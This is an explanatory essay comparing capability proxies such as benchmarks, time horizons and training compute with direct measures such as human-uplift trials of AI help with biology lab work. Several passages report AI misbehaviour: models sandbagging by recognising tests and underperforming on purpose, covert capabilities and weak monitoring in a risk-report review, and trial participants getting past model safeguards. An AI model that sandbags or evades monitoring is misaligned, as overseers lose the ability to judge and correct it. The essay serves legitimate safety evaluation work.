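# Measuring AI danger by uplift and observed harm, compared with capability scales

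## What direct measures and proxy scales are

Developers and governments have to decide when an AI system is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but they have not settled on what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a model's severe risks as intolerable unless they could mitigate them. They did not specify whether they would define those thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk itself, or by something else. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training, and presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

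Measures of AI danger fall into two groups, direct measures and proxy scales. Proxy scales measure an AI system's ability or size, from which people infer its danger. They include benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test questions or tasks), time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate) and training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model).

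Direct measures assess harm, or something close to it. In a human-uplift trial, researchers assign people to do a worrying task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with or without AI, and compare the results. In a red-team test, testers act as adversaries and try to bypass a model's safeguards, or an AI system attacks a simulated target. Records of past misuse are also a direct measure.

### The chain from capability to harm

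Suppose the worry is that AI will help criminals write malicious software. Several things have to be true before that worry turns into damage:

1. A model can do the relevant work.
2. A criminal can get access to that ability, either by getting past the model's refusals or by obtaining a copy without safeguards.
3. The criminal can use it well enough to do better than before.
4. The criminal actually attempts an attack.
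5. The attack succeeds and does damage.

A high score at the first link leaves the other four open. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, accordingly call capabilities indicators of risk and not measures of it. Their model of a cybercrime scenario has six parts: the number of groups that might attack, how often they try, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage from a completed attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also uses six parameters, for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic. Stripped down, both come to roughly the same multiplication:

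$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times c \times a \times s \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in some group, $c$ the share of them who could carry out the technical work, $a$ the number of attempts per capable person per year, $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage if it does. The first three links of the chain are all part of $c$. If AI doubles $c$ and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles, but other factors may well change too. In one of Righetti's scenarios, people with a science or engineering degree become more able to make a virus and also twice as likely to try.

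The measures apply to different points in this chain. Benchmarks and time horizons measure the first link, capability, while training compute is an input to capability. Even measurements of capability depend on elicitation, the effort and skill that testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that testers did not prompt and equip it properly.

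A red-team success rate is the share of attempts in which testers get past a safeguard, or in which an AI system completes a simulated attack. The safeguard version measures the second link, while the simulated attack version measures, under artificial conditions, the first link and part of the fifth. Neither gives the share of real criminals who would succeed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for designing and reviewing uplift trials, states that red-teaming looks for worst cases rather than estimating what a typical user would achieve. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each try had a 5% chance and the tries were independent, someone who made twenty would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

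Human-uplift trials measure the third link, and their results also depend on the first two, since participants can only benefit from what the model can do and does not refuse to do. The trials do not measure intent. Only observed misuse, meaning harmful use of AI that developers, security firms or authorities detect, covers the fourth and fifth links under real conditions, and it leaves out whatever goes undetected. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that drew public attention over those that are most likely or most severe. Few recorded incidents can mean few attempts or poor detection.

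Uplift trials are direct measures only in a relative sense. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists or ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they give students or professionals a benign task that resembles the dangerous one. The result is still a proxy for harm, though it is several steps closer to harm than an exam score.

### What fixes the size of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has also used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved. The paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presumes that AI helps, and sometimes AI makes no difference or makes people do worse.

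The uplift a trial measures also depends on the trial's design, not only on the model. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, and their accounts show how much the design affects the result.

A comparison group with access to only the internet used to be a fairly good stand-in for people without AI, but search engines now show everyone AI-written answers. Some trials have therefore tried to restrict the comparison group to something like the internet of 2023, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. If people in that group read AI answers anyway, or secretly use a chatbot, the measured gap between the groups will usually shrink even though the AI under test is as helpful as ever. One of the interviewees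 contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

A researcher could instead compare a new model with last year's model. This is a legitimate way to measure what the new release adds, but small additions over several releases can add up to a large total that no single comparison shows. Medical trials have a similar problem with comparisons. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting clinical trials, cites a review of 214 paediatric trials whose reports described the comparison care less completely than the treatment.

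Uplift depends on users' skill at the task and their skill with AI. An expert who nearly always succeeds unaided has little room to improve, while a novice may lack the knowledge to act on good advice. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of learning. A trial with people new to AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same model will help people once they have had it for a year.

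The task is harder to get right. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought that planning an attack on paper was a highly dubious proxy for carrying one out. Laboratory work is closer to a real attack, but researchers have to choose which equipment to supply, which excludes other routes to the same end. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

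Finally, a trial's result depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. A trial with refusals switched on estimates how much help a user gets from the product as sold, while a trial with them off estimates the help available to someone who has defeated the safeguards or obtained an unprotected copy. Both estimates are useful, but a report is very hard to interpret if it doesn't state which one it gives. Updates can also change the safeguards. One team told Paskov and colleagues that the model they had planned to use in their experiment began to refuse far more often after an update, and that they could no longer get the earlier version.

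### Ratios and percentage points

The same result can look large or small. In an invented example, 1,000 people work on each of two tasks without AI, and another 1,000 work on each with it.

| Invented task | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 4% | 2 | 2 percentage points | 20 |
| Moderate | 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 percentage points | 400 |

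The success rate doubles with AI in both rows. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one type of medical experiment, recommends giving both the ratio and the difference, because a ratio alone can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare.

A small difference in rates can still matter for danger. In the multiplication above, expected harm is proportional to $c$, so raising $c$ from 2% to 4% doubles the harm, just as raising it from 40% to 80% does. The number of newly capable people depends on the difference, which is 20 in every 1,000 for the first change. If the hard task is what stands between a large population and a catastrophe, those 20 people could matter a great deal. A reader needs the starting rate, the finishing rate and some idea of what harm the task's difficulty prevents.

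### Randomisation, confidence intervals and power

If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, those who choose it may be more motivated or more capable, and would have done better anyway. Most uplift trials avoid this by assigning people at random. The standard reason, given in the glossary of *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), is that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to existing differences. Chance can still put more able people in one group, and researchers use statistics to estimate how much that could affect the results.

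A confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. For the hard task in the invented example, the 95% interval around the 2-point difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. With only 50 people in each group, the same percentages would mean one success in one group and two in the other, and the interval would run from roughly −5 to +9 points (the usual approximation is crude with counts this small). That result would be compatible with AI making people worse at the task or more than quadrupling their success rate. The 95% means that over many valid trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, not that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

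Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Smaller effects take larger trials to detect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 people per group, while a rise from 40% to 80% takes a little over 20. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If a trial of that size is split evenly and 20% of the comparison group succeed, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 25 percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

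A trial that finds "no statistically significant uplift" may still have missed a large effect, because noise in a small study can hide one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when data at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time if AI had no effect and the study's other assumptions held. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists concluding from a non-significant result that there is no effect, or only a small one, as a common error. For a safety decision, the top of the confidence interval is often more useful than whether the result was significant, because it shows how much uplift the trial has failed to rule out.

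There is some disagreement about how statistically strict these studies should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance cut-off of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, to limit false positives in a young field. But at any given trial size, a stricter cut-off makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is a problem when the claim is about danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that no study size is objectively optimal, and that these studies should aim to understand how uplift comes about and how different people work with AI. Close observation of that kind can explain where people get stuck, but it cannot set an upper limit on the size of the effect, which is usually needed for a decision about safeguards.

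### Lead time and the basic trade-off

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. In practice, the margin that matters is lead time minus the time needed to prepare a response. Suppose a warning comes nine months before serious harm and the safeguard takes six months to build, leaving a margin of three months. If the measurement had taken four months longer, the warning would have come only five months before the harm, and the safeguard would have been ready a month too late.

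According to an essay published in February 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recent filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The essay distinguishes the date when a company must start building a safeguard from the date when the safeguard must work reliably. A measurement that arrives before the safeguard is needed can still come too late for the company to start building it on time.

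Proxy scales tend to be available early, but their results can be hard to relate to real-world risk. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as easy to measure and forecast early in development, but a very imperfect proxy for risk. They rate capabilities as a better proxy that is still easier to evaluate than risk itself. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a model scores 60% on a biology benchmark, it is not immediately clear what that implies for real-world risk.

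Direct measures are more informative about harm than proxy scales, but they cost more to repeat and their results come later. According to the METR essay, one eight-week laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Benchmarks can cost as much to build, and the essay puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But an existing benchmark can be run on a new model within days, whereas repeating a trial requires a new group of people.

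## Capability scales used as proxies for danger

### Question-and-answer tests

A set of questions with fixed answers is the quickest proxy scale to rerun. The best-known example in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and an answer counts as right only if it picks out every true statement in a list. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

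The 94% compares the model with experts and doesn't measure how much it would help a novice. A novice using the model has to know what to ask, recognise which part of the answer matters and then do the work by hand, without the list of statements to judge that the test provides. The trials with people discussed later test whether high scores carry over to practical work. Practising virologists also got most of the questions wrong on average, so a person can evidently be competent in the laboratory without doing well on this test.

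### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

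$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A stronger system has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The horizon at 80% reliability is shorter. If $\beta$ were 0.6, it would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come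 from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 10-fold at the newer one. A company that expected an eightfold rise to take 21 months would see it in less than 11.

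The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks, which is one reason it built a harder set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either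 direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 earlier tasks was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

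Judging danger from these results requires knowing how far they extend beyond tidy software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, so the software chart can't be used to infer a model's time horizon for hacking. Lyptus Research has built a separate version for offensive cybersecurity. Models also look much less capable on ordinary work inside AI companies than on the software chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about internal use. At 80% reliability, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A gap that large is hard to attribute to noise, but some of it may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a different index into time horizons, and some from real requests that nobody could have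 completed.

### Composite indices and training compute

The index Naam converted is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one number by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much like the equation above but without human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that leaving out human time lets the index cover far more tests, but gives it a scale with no outside meaning. Nobody can tell from a ten-point gain what a model can now do.

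A single number also hides differences between models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard for its employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met that standard on any task. Averaging is an even bigger problem for someone worried about a specific danger, because a model could improve sharply at virology while its overall index barely moved.

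Training compute is an even weaker indicator of any particular skill. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$.

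Legal thresholds for training compute stay fixed while training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In the second case, a count of the small model's training operations may miss most of the compute that went into it. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it is a reasonable way to decide which developers a law should cover.

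### Capability thresholds in place of stated risk

Most company safety frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets this threshold under two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and it must be able to plausibly attribute the change to AI automating the research. Anthropic stated in its November 2026 share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it had already done so by then.

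Capability scales do not measure the probability that something will go wrong. The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues mainly follow defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under that approach, an organisation decides at the start how much risk it will accept and later checks whether it has stayed within that limit. Ziosi and colleagues argue that emerging practice in frontier AI does not fully align with established risk management and may undermine it in places. They also note that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other software around it, which makes it hard to set a limit on "the capability of the model".

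That criticism applies well to capability thresholds. Suppose two models are equally good at biology, but one is available only to a few hundred vetted scientists while anyone can download the other. Both fall on the same side of any capability threshold, but their risks are very different. Laws can have a similar gap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It sets no number for likelihood and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

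Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a limit on risk, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because estimates of risk are still so unreliable. That seems sensible, provided somebody sets the risk limit. Otherwise a company can cross a threshold without anyone knowing how much the danger has changed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but readers could not have learned from the threshold alone how early the warning was.

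### The rule-out argument

Proxy scales are most useful when scores are low. If a harmful task requires an ability that a model clearly lacks, the model cannot help much with the task, whatever its safeguards. A high score supports a much weaker conclusion, because the later steps between capability and harm may still not occur.

An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would give serious help with some attack. The table gives the updated chance for each test result.

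| Invented test | Dangerous models that score high | Harmless models that score high | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Often misses dangerous models | 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Nearly every model scores high | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, a low score cuts the chance that a model is dangerous to about a tenth of what it was. A high score raises that chance by only about half, and most high-scoring models are still harmless.

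A dangerous model can score low on a capability scale. Elicitation may have been weak, or the model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be more aware of being evaluated than the company believes. The harmful task may also not require the ability being tested. Virologists scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model with the same score would look weak next to o3, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that it knows too little to help anyone, because the virologists know enough to do the work.

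### What saturation does to the argument

The last row of the table is a saturated test, for which the chance of danger stays at 20% whatever the score. In practice, models stop getting low scores, so evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out danger, but the high scores do not show that the danger has arrived.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks in wide use. They compared the scores of the best model, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, on each one:

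$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here SE is the statistical noise in the difference between the two scores. If the top five are so close that noise could explain the gap, $R$ is near zero and the saturation index $S$ is near one. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9). Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

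The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each one as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, their method gives an index of about 0.86, which is high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives about 0.05, which is low. When they used the full number of questions across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the "nearly half" figure.

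The paper's definition of saturation is also not quite the one that matters for ruling out danger. Five models bunched together at 20% on a very hard test would get a high index, even though the test could still show that none of them can do the task. The sample consists of general benchmarks, not tests of dangerous abilities. Keeping the questions private did not seem to delay saturation, which would matter a lot for dangerous-capability tests if it held up, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

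### A judgement of low risk that rested on capability

Anthropic applied the rule-out argument to a real decision in its August 2026 risk report. One section covers misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Its other claims concern how the models behave and whether safeguards would catch them.

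Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

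If the judgement rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it will soon be out of date. The risk report covered models up to 15 July, and the review came out on 20 October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would have grown by about 85% in between. This growth doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong by October, because nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to cause this kind of harm. But someone has to make the argument again for each stronger model, with tests hard enough for that model to fail.

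### Harder tests

Such tests are getting harder to build. The tests that followed the saturated quizzes include ReproBAIT and the biology evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, which describes the model's safety testing. METR's November 2026 update added much longer software tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation.

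Models have more room to improve on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers graded the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

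These open-ended tasks lack some of the advantages of proxy scales. METR already needs at least one to two weeks per model to measure a time horizon with automatic scoring. Grading open-ended work by hand takes additional expert time, and the scores depend partly on the graders' opinions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

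## Trials of AI help to people doing biology

In the first sizeable trials, people planned a biological attack on paper. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which 36 people, from novices to experts, used either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans written with one model scored slightly lower and plans written with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

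The same year, OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but again the increases were not statistically significant. RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker safeguards.

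Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. By spring 2025, models were outscoring virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the open question was whether a beginner could use the models' knowledge to do laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest test of that question between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

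Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used low-risk substitutes and together modeled the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The design avoided several common problems with uplift trials. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the comparison group. Only 4 of that group's 76 members reported occasionally using AI for study, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards probably don't explain the result.

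The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). In absolute terms, the interval runs from about 99 fewer successes per 1,000 people with AI to about 69 more.

The results for single tasks look a little better for AI:

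| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and people with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, against 63% of those without, which was a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and they tested only for a benefit from AI. This result would be borderline under the more usual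 test for a difference in either direction.

The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was also ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who gets far into a task is also counted at every earlier step, so a few extra people starting each task could put the AI group ahead at nearly every step. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

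### What the pooled estimate can exclude

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the effect lies in that interval. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

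Given this interval, AI is very unlikely to triple the success rate on a typical task. A doubling is quite possible, but AI may also have no effect or make people slightly worse. The interval describes an average, so a few unusually able or persistent people, who may matter most, could still benefit greatly. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered.

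The trial had low power because the researchers misjudged how difficult the core tasks would be. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also has limits that a larger one of the same kind would share. Participants did the tasks separately and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so success did not show that they could run a whole project alone. They had four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models with specialised tools built around them.

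Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in METR's February 2026 essay that the result still surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also measured what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, readers can compare it with that baseline.

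### Larger gains at the computer

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%.

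The trial's best-known result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates. Here the success rate rose by a factor of about 3.5, still far more than the 1.42 at the bench.

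On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. These results show that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer many questions that experts find hard under time pressure, but not that the novice has an expert's ability.

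Novices with AI also often did worse than the models alone. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. About 83% of these novices tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is normally a good habit, but it lowers scores when the checker knows much less than the model.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that people using AI can outperform the models alone.

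AI made no clear difference on one long virology design problem. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage of using the models, which could have helped novices find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

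The trial's small size is a more general weakness. Six of the eight test sets relied on ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science backgrounds did the coding and design work, usually one task each. Some participants in both groups had previously evaluated AI models or practised writing prompts, so they may have benefited more from the models than a typical beginner would.

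Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past safeguards. The figure comes from an analysis of what people wrote, and it counts those who gave no sign of difficulty. Some of them may have run into refusals without mentioning it, or may never have asked for anything that a safeguard would block.

### A pilot with ten people

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US ran a laboratory trial before Active Site published its results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day biology task. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

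If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The figures for the group without AI don't add up, because the text describes one success and then one more but gives the total as three.

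The observations are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

The pilot's designers concluded that their task was too easy, because a trial can't show much uplift if most people succeed without AI. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. Active Site's trial shows that a task can also be too hard. When only 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a trial with about 75 people per group can detect little except a very large effect. Active Site would probably have learned more from a task that roughly a quarter of unaided novices could finish.

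### Experts and written plans

Anthropic has published several of its own trials in its system cards. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also note that earlier uplift trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, which is very few for such an important decision.

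Later cards describe trials of people with much more training. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that PhD-level biologists with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task as those with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 participants in which the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

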